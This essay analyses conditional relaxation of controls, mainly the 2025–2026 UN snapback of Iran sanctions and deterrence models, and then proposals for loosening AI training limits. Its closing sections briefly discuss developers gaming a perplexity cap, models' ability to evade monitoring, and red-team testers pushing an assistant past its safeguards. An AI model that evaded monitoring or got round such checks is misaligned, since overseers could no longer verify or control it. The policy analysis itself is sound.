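| Choose a chair for the committee | Agreement among Council members, including the permanent five | No chair by September 2026 |
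| Appoint the experts | Consensus | China and Russia rejected the candidates |
| Update the sanctions list | Consensus | China and Russia apparently opposed the American request |
| Extend the panel's mandate | Nine votes and no veto | China and Russia vetoed it in September 2026 |

In the votes on both the meetings and the panel, eleven Council members voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Eleven votes were enough to hold the meetings, because procedural decisions can't be vetoed, but not to keep the panel.

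Western governments tried to run the committee without a chair. In March 2026 the United States, which held the Council presidency, took over the chair's functions and drafted the report that the committee must give the Council every ninety days. The committee must agree on these reports by consensus, and China and Russia objected, so the Council held its meeting on the committee without an agreed report.

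The dispute also spread to sanctions unrelated to Iran. Council members normally settle the chairs of all their committees together, and by August 2026 they had gone eight months without agreeing on any. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reports that this was the longest such delay in the Council's history. Each month's Council president had to act as caretaker. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told Massoud that Russia was retaliating for the return of the Iran sanctions, with implicit support from China.

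The revived panel's position was weaker still because its mandate ran only until 26 September 2026, whereas the committee has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes. The Secretary-General proposed experts for the panel, but the committee never approved them. On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend the mandate by a year. China and Russia vetoed the request, and the mandate expired before the panel had any members.

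The governments that triggered the return should not have been surprised by any of this. In September 2025, Security Council Report (2025) noted that some analysts expected China and Russia to challenge the revival of the committee and the panel. Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the snapback by whether the United States and the Europeans could recreate the panel, a test it failed.

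### The nuclear agency's referral

The IAEA supplied new grounds for action on 9 September 2026, when its board of governors voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in twenty years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). Since Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors had not accounted for the country's most highly enriched uranium, which the agency put at 440.9 kilograms.

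The previous referral, in 2006, led to the first of the six resolutions within months. This time the Council had already adopted the resolutions, but its members could not agree on whether they were in force. The day after the board's vote, Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Council that Moscow would not allow the sanctions to return "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A finding by inspectors can strengthen the case for enforcement, but under the Council's rules it is not enough to get a chair or an expert appointed.

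### Monitoring outside the Council

After the September veto, the United States said it would stop trying to establish the panel within the committee and would focus on finding a chair and updating the sanctions list, Anadolu Agency reported. France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. By 1 October, the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

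The likely model is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which eleven countries set up to monitor sanctions on North Korea after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel's mandate in March 2024. The mandate ended that April. The new team's steering committee first met in February 2025, according to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025). Even determined governments took about ten months to replace the panel.

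No permanent member can veto such a team, and governments can share intelligence with it that they might not give to a panel with Russian and Chinese experts. But the team's findings carry less weight for the same reason. According to WorldECR's (2025) summary, the Lowy Institute's *Monitoring without mandate* (2025) argues that other countries may disregard a group without UN backing and that enforcement will be difficult. The problem would probably be worse for Iran than for North Korea. Russia calls the North Korean sanctions outdated, but it denies that the Iranian ones exist, so it would reject a team's findings however good the evidence.

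Governments also have options inside the UN. According to the International Crisis Group, when the panel on North Korea closed, diplomats considered asking the General Assembly to create a monitoring body, because no country has a veto there. In June 2026 Liberia proposed that the UN Secretariat temporarily report on the Iran sanctions. Either arrangement would look more neutral than a team of Western allies, but the Security Council would have to request the Secretariat's reports, and China and Russia could try to block that request too.

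### Who has complied since

The panel would have provided the best evidence on compliance. Without it, most public claims about breaches come from governments in a dispute with Iran or Russia.

The clearest allegations concern arms. The American diplomat Tammy Bruce told the Council in June 2026 that Russia had supplied attack helicopters to Iran that January, in breach of Resolution 1929. According to an editorial by the US government's broadcaster, VOA, Bruce also said that Russia had repeatedly acquired short-range ballistic missiles from Iran, in breach of Resolution 1747. If the helicopter allegation is true, a permanent member of the Council broke one of the main restored rules within four months of the sanctions' return. Any missile deliveries before the sanctions returned could not have breached Resolution 1747, which was not then in force.

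None of the six UN resolutions bans countries from buying Iranian oil, so oil sales are a poor test of the UN sanctions, though they are often treated as one. The bans come from the United States and the European Union. A Chinese refinery that buys Iranian crude may therefore face American penalties without breaking any UN rule. Changes in the oil trade since February 2026 are even less informative, because American and Israeli strikes began a war that month, Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. That leaves about five months in which trade figures could show an effect of the UN sanctions' return, and the European sanctions were also back in force during that time.

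American sanctions also continue without the committee. On the day of the veto, the United States added two companies to its own list, including BitBank, which it accused of helping Iran evade sanctions through digital currency, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). Washington can enforce its sanctions by threatening to cut foreign companies off from the US financial system. The effect of American sanctions on Iran is not evidence that the UN sanctions work.

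Iran's own compliance is hard to measure. Resolution 1737 requires Iran to stop enriching uranium and to let the IAEA verify this. The British ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, said Iran had kept inspectors out of key facilities, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). Keeping them out is itself a breach, and it also makes it hard to know whether Iran has stopped enriching.

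The legal dispute has probably made compliance worse, though it was never good. *Snapback*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, describes compliance with UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea as spotty "even at the best of times", with Russian and Chinese companies and banks among the offenders. Since 2025, a government has been able to trade with Iran openly and cite two permanent members' view that the sanctions ended. Sedehi expects many countries to use that argument.

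### What would have to stay in place during the relief

CITES avoids much of this trouble because its downgrades are partial. The Secretariat and the Standing Committee keep working after elephants move to Appendix II, and they would apply the stricter rules if elephants returned to Appendix I. The Iran deal removed nearly all the sanctions machinery along with the sanctions, so the Council had to rebuild it when its members disagreed most.

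For the sanctions to work from the day they returned, the drafters would have needed to keep the committee in existence, with few duties, while the sanctions were lifted. They would also have needed a rule for choosing its chair without a new agreement. For example, the chair could have passed each January to the next elected member in alphabetical order, skipping any country that declined. The drafters would also have had to change the committee's consensus rule, since members' objections could otherwise have left the chair able to do little.

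The Council needed to appoint the panel's members before anyone declared a breach, ideally in 2015, when Russia and China wanted the deal and the Western governments could still refuse to lift the sanctions. By 2026 the Western governments had nothing left to withhold. The Council could have approved a list of experts before the relief began and let each expert serve until it agreed on a successor. It could also have extended the panel's mandate for as long as the sanctions were in force. Even then, the panel would still need the right to publish its reports without the committee's consent.

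The sanctions list would also have needed upkeep. Each year, someone would have had to remove people who had died and record new company names in case sanctions returned. Updating the list publicly would have discouraged the trade that the relief was meant to allow, since banks avoid any company that may soon face sanctions. A confidential list would have done less harm, but the companies on it could not have challenged mistakes. Each government would also have had to keep a dormant law ready, as the European Union did with its regulation.

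The cost is modest. Resolution 1929 allowed for up to eight experts. If each cost $300,000 a year, including travel and support, a full panel would have cost $2.4 million a year, or about $23 million over the nine years and eight months of relief. Two experts who kept the records current and trained the others when needed would have cost about $6 million over the same period. The Council would have had to secure that money at the start, because otherwise a government that wanted to weaken reversion could press for cuts in years without a breach.

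The political drawbacks are greater. Iran would have seen a standing panel as a sign that the relief was temporary, and might have asked for more in return or refused the deal. The experts would have had little to do for years and some incentive to find problems. Automatic mandates are also hard to end. If the panel could close only when the Council voted to lift the sanctions, the United States could use its veto to keep both in place long after Iran had returned to compliance.

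Even this much preparation would not have made Russia comply. A working panel could have investigated the helicopters and published its findings, which might have embarrassed Moscow or deterred smaller suppliers, but it could not have stopped the delivery. Governments deciding whether to accept a downgrade should therefore ask how much of the old control they and their allies could enforce on their own if a powerful member refused to recognise that the control had returned. For Iran, that meant mainly American and European sanctions, which did not depend on the Council.

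## Whether the threat of reversion keeps parties compliant

The threat of losing relief deters a party from breaching the conditions only if it expects to lose more than it would gain. Iran kept to the nuclear deal while it could hope for trade and investment in return. After the United States left in 2018, most of that benefit disappeared, and the threat of snapback did not stop Iran from exceeding the deal's limits.

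### How large a gain the threat can deter

Let v be the value of relief to a party each year. The party can breach its conditions for a one-time gain, g. With probability p, others detect the breach and punish it with permanent reversion from the following year. The party values each year's benefits at a fraction δ of the previous year's, so a patient party has a δ close to 1.

From next year onwards, relief is worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). A party that breaches loses this amount with probability p, so it complies if

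g ≤ pδv/(1 − δ)

With v = 10 and δ = 0.9, future relief is worth 90. If p is 0.5, the party will pass up any gain from breaking the conditions that is 45 or less. If p is only 0.1, the limit is 9. Impatience can lower the limit just as much. A government that expects to lose office soon might have a δ of 0.5, which would make its limit 5 even with p at 0.5.

The formula assumes that the party breaches once and that reversion is permanent. The first assumption is fairly harmless, because the limit is the same for a party that breaches every year, with the same gain and risk each time, until somebody punishes it. The second matters more, because the limit at p = 0.5 falls from 45 to about 12 if the party loses its relief for only three years. Reversion may also free the party from its own obligations. If that freedom is worth 4 a year, the party's net loss is only 6 a year, and the limit under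 permanent reversion is 27.

The threat of reversion does little to encourage compliance after a one-off sale. Once the southern African countries had sold their ivory in 2008, they had no further legal ivory exports to lose, and their only trade incentive to keep the terms was the hope of another sale. Kazakhstan, by contrast, can lose later shipments of saiga horn if it breaks the terms after the first.

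### Relief that companies hesitated to use

Governments can lift sanctions, but the economic benefit depends on whether companies then invest. Iran's development plan for 2017 to 2021 counted on about $50 billion in new foreign investment deals, according to fDi Intelligence. Oil production and exports rose a great deal, but by August 2017 there had been no surge of major investment, as CNN's *Trump keeps scaring investors away from Iran* (2017) reported. The German chemicals company BASF had reportedly considered spending $6 billion. But by January 2018 no European petrochemical company had agreed to build a large plant in Iran, according to ICIS's *Western petchem progress slow in Iran despite promise, US casts a shadow* (2018).

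A survey from that winter, reported in Bourse & Bazaar's *The Economic Implementation of the JCPOA* (2018), gives some idea of why. It covered 63 senior managers at multinationals pursuing business in Iran, half of them at organisations with 10,000 or more employees. Of the managers surveyed, 83 per cent said that companies were moving more slowly than they could. Asked for the main obstacle, 32 per cent named compliance with sanctions, 21 per cent access to finance and 20 per cent political and reputational risk. The survey left out companies that had already given up on Iran, so it may understate how cautious companies were.

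Fear of reversion was only one reason companies held back from investing in Iran. American banks still could not handle dollar transactions involving Iran, and European executives were already complaining about this in April 2016, according to Fortune's *Concerns Mount That U.S. Rules Are Impeding Western Investment in Iran* (2016). Crisis Group's *The Iran Nuclear Deal at Two* (2018) also cites weaknesses in Iran's own economy. The best evidence that fear mattered is the reaction to President Trump's refusal to certify the deal in October 2017. He kept waiving the sanctions, so the relief was legally intact, but 51 per cent of the managers surveyed said the decision had hurt their investment plans.

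This caution weakens the threat. If companies use only two-fifths of the relief, v falls from 10 to 4 and the limit falls from 45 to 18. Iran then has more reason to breach, which gives companies more reason to stay away.

A guaranteed period for winding up business reduces the risk to companies. According to Steptoe's *OFAC Sets Out 180-Day Wind Down Period If Iran Sanctions Snap Back*, the US Treasury at first promised only to minimise the effect of returning sanctions on companies' legitimate activities, which did little to reassure many of them. In December 2016, eleven months after the relief began, OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016) said that companies would generally get 180 days and could collect payment for goods they had already delivered. When the sanctions returned in 2018, some businesses, including sellers of passenger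 aircraft, had only ninety days from the announcement, until 6 August, according to OFAC (2018).

### The American withdrawal and Iran's response

Iran was complying with the nuclear deal when the United States withdrew from it in May 2018. The IAEA had verified Iran's compliance nine times by the end of 2017, Crisis Group reported. In November 2017, Iran held 96.7 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, less than a third of the 300 kilograms it was allowed.

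American sanctions were fully back by early November 2018. They threatened foreign as well as American companies, and European investment, trade and oil purchases almost disappeared, according to J Street's *What Are “Snapback Sanctions” and What Comes Next?* (2025). The UN sanctions were still lifted. In *Snapback Sanctions on Iran*, Rome and Dugit-Gros (2022) expected their return to do Iran little further economic harm because they did not cover oil. The Europeans could therefore threaten to take away only a small part of what Iran had hoped to gain. If that part is worth 1 a year instead of 10, the limit in the example falls from 45 to 4.5.

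Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019 and went further in steps, enriching more uranium to higher levels and refusing some requests from inspectors. By April 2020 it would have needed an estimated 3.8 months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Obama Officials Support U.S. Unilateral Snapback of Iran Sanctions* (2020). Five years later its stock of enriched uranium was more than 80 times what it had been in November 2017.

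This sequence fits the model well, since Iran complied while it had a lot to lose and breached after losing most of it. But it is a single case, and Iran's leaders may have acted partly from anger or to satisfy critics at home. The small steps also have more than one explanation, since they made it harder for the Europeans to justify full snapback at any one moment and gave Iran something to trade back in talks.

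### Why a severe penalty may go unused

From the start, critics of the deal predicted that Iran would commit small violations. Satloff (2015), in *What's Really Wrong with the Iran Nuclear Deal*, compared snapback to a legal system with the death penalty for every crime, in which anything less than a capital crime goes unpunished. Senate testimony published by the Washington Institute included the same comparison and a prediction that Iran would violate the deal only slightly each time. Dennis Ross, a fellow at the same institute, wanted a penalty for every violation, however small.

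Reversion also hurts the governments that impose it, because they lose the limits and inspections they bargained for. Suppose they would lose 50 if the deal ended and 5 from a small breach. They will then tolerate the breach. Iran can predict this, so p is close to zero for small breaches, however good the inspectors are. A milder penalty may deter more if governments are readier to use it, as the table shows for v = 10 and δ = 0.9.

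| What the party loses | Chance that a breach leads to this penalty | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| All relief, permanently | 50% | 45 |
| All relief, permanently | 10% | 9 |
| All relief, for three years | 50% | 12 |
| One-fifth of the relief, permanently | 80% | 14 |

Supporters of the deal replied that milder penalties existed. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew told Congress in July 2015 that the United States could restore its own sanctions "in whole or in part" and would answer small violations with small sanctions. Levine (2015), in *The Truth about Enforcing the Iran Nuclear Agreement*, recalled that Iran had fed uranium into an advanced centrifuge in 2014, under an earlier interim agreement. The other governments objected publicly, Iran stopped, and diplomats wrote a clearer rule.

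They settled small disputes under the 2015 deal in much the same way. In the first year, Iran twice produced too much heavy water, a material used in some reactors, but it did not do so in the second. It also installed thirteen advanced centrifuges under a plan that allowed "roughly" ten, and after long debates it accepted a limit of eleven. Satloff's prediction was therefore too gloomy for the years when Iran wanted to keep the deal.

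Resolution 2231 did not provide for a partial snapback, so all six old resolutions would return together. Levine had expected this prospect to make undecided governments eager to negotiate something milder, which the United States could veto if it was too weak. In September 2025, governments reached no such compromise. The two drafts that failed in the Council would have continued the relief or allowed more time, but neither would have restored only some of the sanctions. Iran had also warned that it might stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned even in part, so a milder penalty could have ended the deal too.

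### How the expiry date forced a decision

The Europeans could have triggered snapback at any point from 2019, as the US government noted in Iran Watch's *The United States Welcomes the Initiation of Snapback* (2025). J Street, an American advocacy group, says they waited because the United States had started the breakdown and because they hoped to use the threat to negotiate a return to compliance or a new deal. Rome and Dugit-Gros called snapback the "emergency stop button" for nuclear negotiations, to be used only when there was no hope of reviving the deal.

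As long as the Europeans could carry out the threat later, they lost little by waiting. That changed as the deadline of 18 October 2025 approached. The procedure took thirty days, so a notice sent after about 17 September would have been too late. They could trigger snapback, persuade the Council to extend the deadline, or let Iran's relief from UN sanctions become permanent while it was far over its limits. Iran did not meet their terms for an extension, and they gave notice.

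The deadline put some pressure on Iran, which signed the Cairo agreement with the IAEA during the thirty days. Rome and Dugit-Gros had expected such a threat to fail, and they were mostly right, since the Europeans refused the agreement and the sanctions returned.

A threat of reversion with an end date is most believable shortly before that date, and a party can escape it by hiding a breach until the date passes. A known date also lets people prepare. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that developers who expected a limit on AI training to lapse could spend the preceding months getting ready to expand.

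Governments still have good reasons to agree on fixed terms. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats a fixed term as insurance against events nobody can foresee. The theory predicts that governments will use fixed terms more when the future is uncertain and they dislike risk, and less when such terms are burdensome. A random sample of agreements supported these predictions. A ten-year term for a deal as uncertain as Iran's fits the pattern, but the right to punish did not have to end while Iran was in breach. The drafters could have paused the term for as long as inspectors reported Iran above its limits.

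### Punishment when nobody is sure who cheated

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, whose members agree to produce less so that prices stay high. Each member can profit by secretly producing more. In a model by James Friedman, companies that infer cheating permanently go back to competing. This threat deters all of them from cheating, so they never have to carry it out.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models companies that cannot easily detect cheating. They observe only the market price, which may fall because one of them cheated or because customers bought less. If it falls below an agreed trigger price, all the companies compete for a fixed time and then return to the agreement. In this model nobody cheats, and the companies know that a low price only reflects weak demand. They still punish one another, because cheating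 would be profitable if low prices went unpunished. In one example, with numbers close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel in the 1880s, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

For a downgrade, the model predicts that a working threat will sometimes lead to reversion even when the party has complied, which is a strong reason to make reversion temporary. If false alarms occurred in one year out of ten and each caused permanent reversion, a compliant party would lose its relief permanently after ten years on average. Snapback had no scheduled end, and it was triggered by a government's judgement rather than a published number, so governments could overlook breaches for as long as they liked.

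CITES parties could copy the cartel by suspending trade in elephant products for two years whenever PIKE passed a set level. They would have to do so even when they believed the exporters were innocent. Diplomats would find that hard to defend and would probably make exceptions until the threat meant little. CITES parties do have one advantage over the cartel, because inspectors can often tell which country broke the rules, while cartel members in this model cannot identify a cheat.

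### The case for an all-or-nothing penalty

With a single penalty, the Security Council does not have to negotiate how many banks to sanction for an extra 40 kilograms of uranium, and members friendly to Iran cannot bargain the response down to a warning. Secretary of State John Kerry told an audience in July 2015 that one country alone could bring back all the sanctions. A list of partial penalties would have been harder to protect from a veto, because the Council would have had to choose among them.

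Later work on cartels by Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti also provides a theoretical argument. Pearce, quoted by yyasuda (2010) in *Green-Porter model and APS (1986)*, writes that punishing a wider range of bad signs more mildly generally loses efficiency, because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well.

Suppose treaty members want to deter a breach that would gain a party 9, and inspectors can measure its stockpile only roughly. Very high readings occur in 20 per cent of years with a breach and 1 per cent of years without one. If the members punish only those readings, a breach raises the chance of punishment by 19 percentage points, so the penalty has to be about 47 (9 ÷ 0.19). An honest party loses an average of about 0.5 a year to false alarms. The members could instead punish any fairly high reading, which occurs in 60 per cent of years with a breach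 and 20 per cent of years without. A penalty of 22.5 would then be enough to deter the breach, but an honest party would lose an average of 4.5 a year, about ten times as much as under the more severe penalty.

This argument depends on the members imposing the severe penalty, which the Europeans took six years to do. A sensible compromise would keep full reversion for major breaches and add a small fixed penalty for minor ones, such as a three-month suspension of one named benefit. If the drafters wrote that penalty into the text as the default, other governments could not weaken it later.

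### Paying to break a rule

Trade agreements often contain escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend an obligation without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that these clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable when leaders cannot predict the political pressure they will face at home. A government under sudden pressure can protect an industry, accept a penalty such as compensating its trading partners, and then return to the rules with its reputation intact. Governments use the clause constantly if the penalty is too small, and abandon the agreement under severe pressure if it is too large.

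On this theory, the Iran deal was brittle because it did not allow a party to break a limit for a short time. A clause might have let Iran exceed its uranium limit for ninety days if it gave notice, admitted extra inspectors and gave up some oil income. In the earlier example, Iran's loss from using the clause would have to be below 45, since Iran would otherwise do better to breach and risk punishment. The loss would also have to be large enough that Iran did not use the clause every quarter.

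Escape clauses suit tariffs better than weapons. A country can remove a tariff after a year with little lasting effect, but Iran's engineers would keep what they learned from running better centrifuges. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements on American and Soviet nuclear weapons had no escape clause. Such a clause would probably not have kept the United States in the Iran deal, because the theory concerns leaders who want to preserve an agreement, and Trump wanted to change this one or leave it.

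### When the controlling side breaks the bargain

The formula assumes that a party keeps its relief if it complies, but Iran complied and still lost most of its relief. If relief has a 10% chance each year of ending even though the party complies, future relief in the example is worth about 43 instead of 90, and at p = 0.5 the limit falls from 45 to 21. Governments therefore weaken the threat of reversion when they withdraw relief without cause.

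The damage can spread to other agreements. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2020) argued that the American attempt at snapback in 2020 strengthened some governments' belief that sanctions never end once imposed. A government that believes this has little reason to make concessions in exchange for sanctions relief.

*What You Should Know about "Snapback"* (Pickering and Luers, 2020), a memorandum by two former American ambassadors, argued that international law barred the United States from restoring UN sanctions on Iran. It relied partly on estoppel, a rule that can stop a state from going back on its earlier statements. In May 2018 the national security adviser, John Bolton, had said that the United States was not using Resolution 2231 "because we're out of the deal". The argument is persuasive, but it could not have lifted the American sanctions that had already driven companies out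 of Iran.

Iran had few remedies, since snapback could only restore sanctions on Iran. It sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 treaty between the two countries, but the first American sanctions returned in the same month as the hearings. Its strongest remedy was to resume nuclear work, which *Iran Nuclear Deal Has Dueling Sanctions 'Snapbacks'* (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2015) described as Iran's own snapback. Iran did resume that work, which gave the Europeans the evidence they later needed to restore sanctions through snapback.

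Crisis Group proposed in January 2018 that European governments revive their blocking regulations, laws meant to shield European companies from American penalties. But such a law could not restore a company's access to the American market, where most large companies did far more business than in Iran.

A better agreement would make relief quick to withdraw after a breach and slow to withdraw otherwise. For example, the United States might have had to give two years' notice unless inspectors reported that Iran was over its limits. A president willing to leave the deal might have ignored that clause too. The governments could have guarded against this by depositing money with a neutral bank, to be paid to Iran if they withdrew relief without a report of a breach from inspectors. Full compensation would bring the limit in the example back to 45, but it is hard to imagine the US Congress approving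 the deposit.

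## What an AI downgrade could be conditional on

Inspectors could weigh uranium in Iran and count marked tusks in southern Africa. Governments that loosened a limit on AI would have fewer things to measure, and they have not agreed which ones matter. Most proposals so far describe what should be true before governments raise a limit, with much less detail on what must stay true afterwards.

### Conditions for raising a limit on training

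Of the existing proposals, Finke's July 2026 paper deals most directly with loosening. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power used to train any AI model. A relaxation condition is something that must happen before the parties raise or lift that cap. Finke looked for precedents in eight sets of treaties, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, and found none that defined a success that would end the limits. Instead, the treaties mainly cover countries that want to leave early.

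Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy is whether a condition tracks the real risk, even when companies with a financial stake try to meet it only on paper. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the parties have met it. Sovereignty is how much freedom each government keeps, including the freedom to withdraw. Precedent is whether earlier treaties successfully used something similar. Finke suggests ranking accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

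| What would loosen the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
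| No condition in the text | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. It is the only entry rated high for accuracy, but it is hard to define. A council of experts could decide when the world was ready, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council. Finke also sketches narrower conditions, such as mathematical proof that a system stays within set bounds, or a model that withstands a fixed period of attack by well-paid testers. The paper recommends none of them.

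Finke puts no numbers on the ranking, but a rough score can be calculated by counting high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, and weighting the four tests 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order. Preparedness then scores 23 out of 30, and the absence of incidents comes second with 21. That second place depends on a medium rating for accuracy, which looks generous given Finke's own doubts about this kind of evidence. With a low rating, the absence of incidents would score 17 and tie for last place.

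Finke recommends putting off the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the controls, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties could not agree on the draft, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

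Under this plan, deadlock favours loosening. If the parties agreed on neither the conditions nor an extension, the cap would apparently lapse, so a government that wanted it gone would only have to keep refusing to agree. Resolution 2231 had the opposite default, because deadlock in the Security Council brought the sanctions back. Finke also gives no rule for lowering the cap again once the parties have raised it, so they have to meet the relaxation conditions only once. The paper comes closest to such a rule when it notes that governments could keep imposing restrictions on a single global project, but it leaves open when they should do so.

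A stricter treaty appears in draft in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn to control it. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. The conditions for lifting them might include:

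- a field of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) with a record of solving problems over several years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models
- a global AI project, under international monitoring, that proceeds with due caution.

Governments might add requirements on unemployment, concentration of power and other problems. The first item on the list, a record of past success, cannot lapse, so it works only as an entry requirement. The other three items can fail later, so governments that lifted the restrictions would have to keep checking them. Experts may change their minds when a new kind of model appears, controls on misuse can weaken, and a cautious project can become careless under a new director.

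A cap on computing power also weakens over time as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall to about a third each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce what had once taken 9 × 10²⁴. If governments raised the cap, found two years later that a condition had failed, and went back to 10²⁴, the cap would allow much more capable models than it originally did. To restore the original control, they would need a cap of about 1.1 × 10²³. This is one reason the draft also bans research that makes training more efficient. A treaty without such a ban would need a formula for adjusting the cap.

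### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on capability itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested that AI developers use a common measure called perplexity. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

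In their post, Altman and Brockman propose "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post). They also propose that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and the test for passing the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor their models. Altman and Brockman don't specify where to set the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

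A limit that moves can still hold companies back if somebody else decides when it moves, so Downes is too harsh in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But the proposal does not yet give that decision to anyone outside the companies, and it calls for safeguards only when a threshold is passed. OpenAI came closer to a rule for reversion in a separate policy statement, which asked governments to set shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop.

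Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Language models learn first by predicting the next piece of a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. For each piece, the model assigns a probability to what actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to go below an agreed perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, and a better model has a lower perplexity. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity over those two words is 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

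Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets out the drawbacks and the figures.

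First, loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for good results on tasks such as coding. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

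Kaplan's second objection is that companies could very easily make the number look worse by changing how they train a model, without making the model weaker. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

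Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) illustrate the second objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* with a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model can still be extremely capable, but it gives every Z in the test a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite. Anyone would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones, they write, auditors would have to read a company's training methods and data and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. It might also be unclear what counts as cheating, since a company could have honest reasons to stop training its models to predict one word at a time.

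Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They also describe a risk in loosening a limit. While the limit holds, companies keep discovering better training methods that they cannot fully use. If the limit is relaxed, or a company breaks it, those methods can all be used at once, and capability may jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. Loosening the limit in small steps, with a test after each one, would reduce that risk. A single large increase could make models too capable for the defences that justified it before anyone had measured the result.

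Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants more attention to AI's share of the work of developing new models and to whether people are getting better at monitoring them. Under a conditional downgrade, a rise in capability would be a sign to governments that old test results may be out of date. A rise in the ability to evade monitoring could itself be a failed condition, because the developer can no longer see what it promised to watch.

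### From safeguard tests to an estimate of risk

Companies already require safeguards for models that reach certain levels of capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High level, at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical level, at which it could create new ones. Models must have safeguards once they reach High. A government would want to know how well those safeguards work and whether they still work a year later.

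A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer and colleagues, in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), wrote one for an imaginary AI assistant. The claim at the top is that, given its safeguards, the assistant does not add more than a set amount of expected large-scale harm. The developer supports this in stages:

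1. Experts on the threat draw up a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Testers try to get the assistant to fulfil them despite its safeguards. For each tester, the developer plots the hours spent against the number of requests fulfilled.
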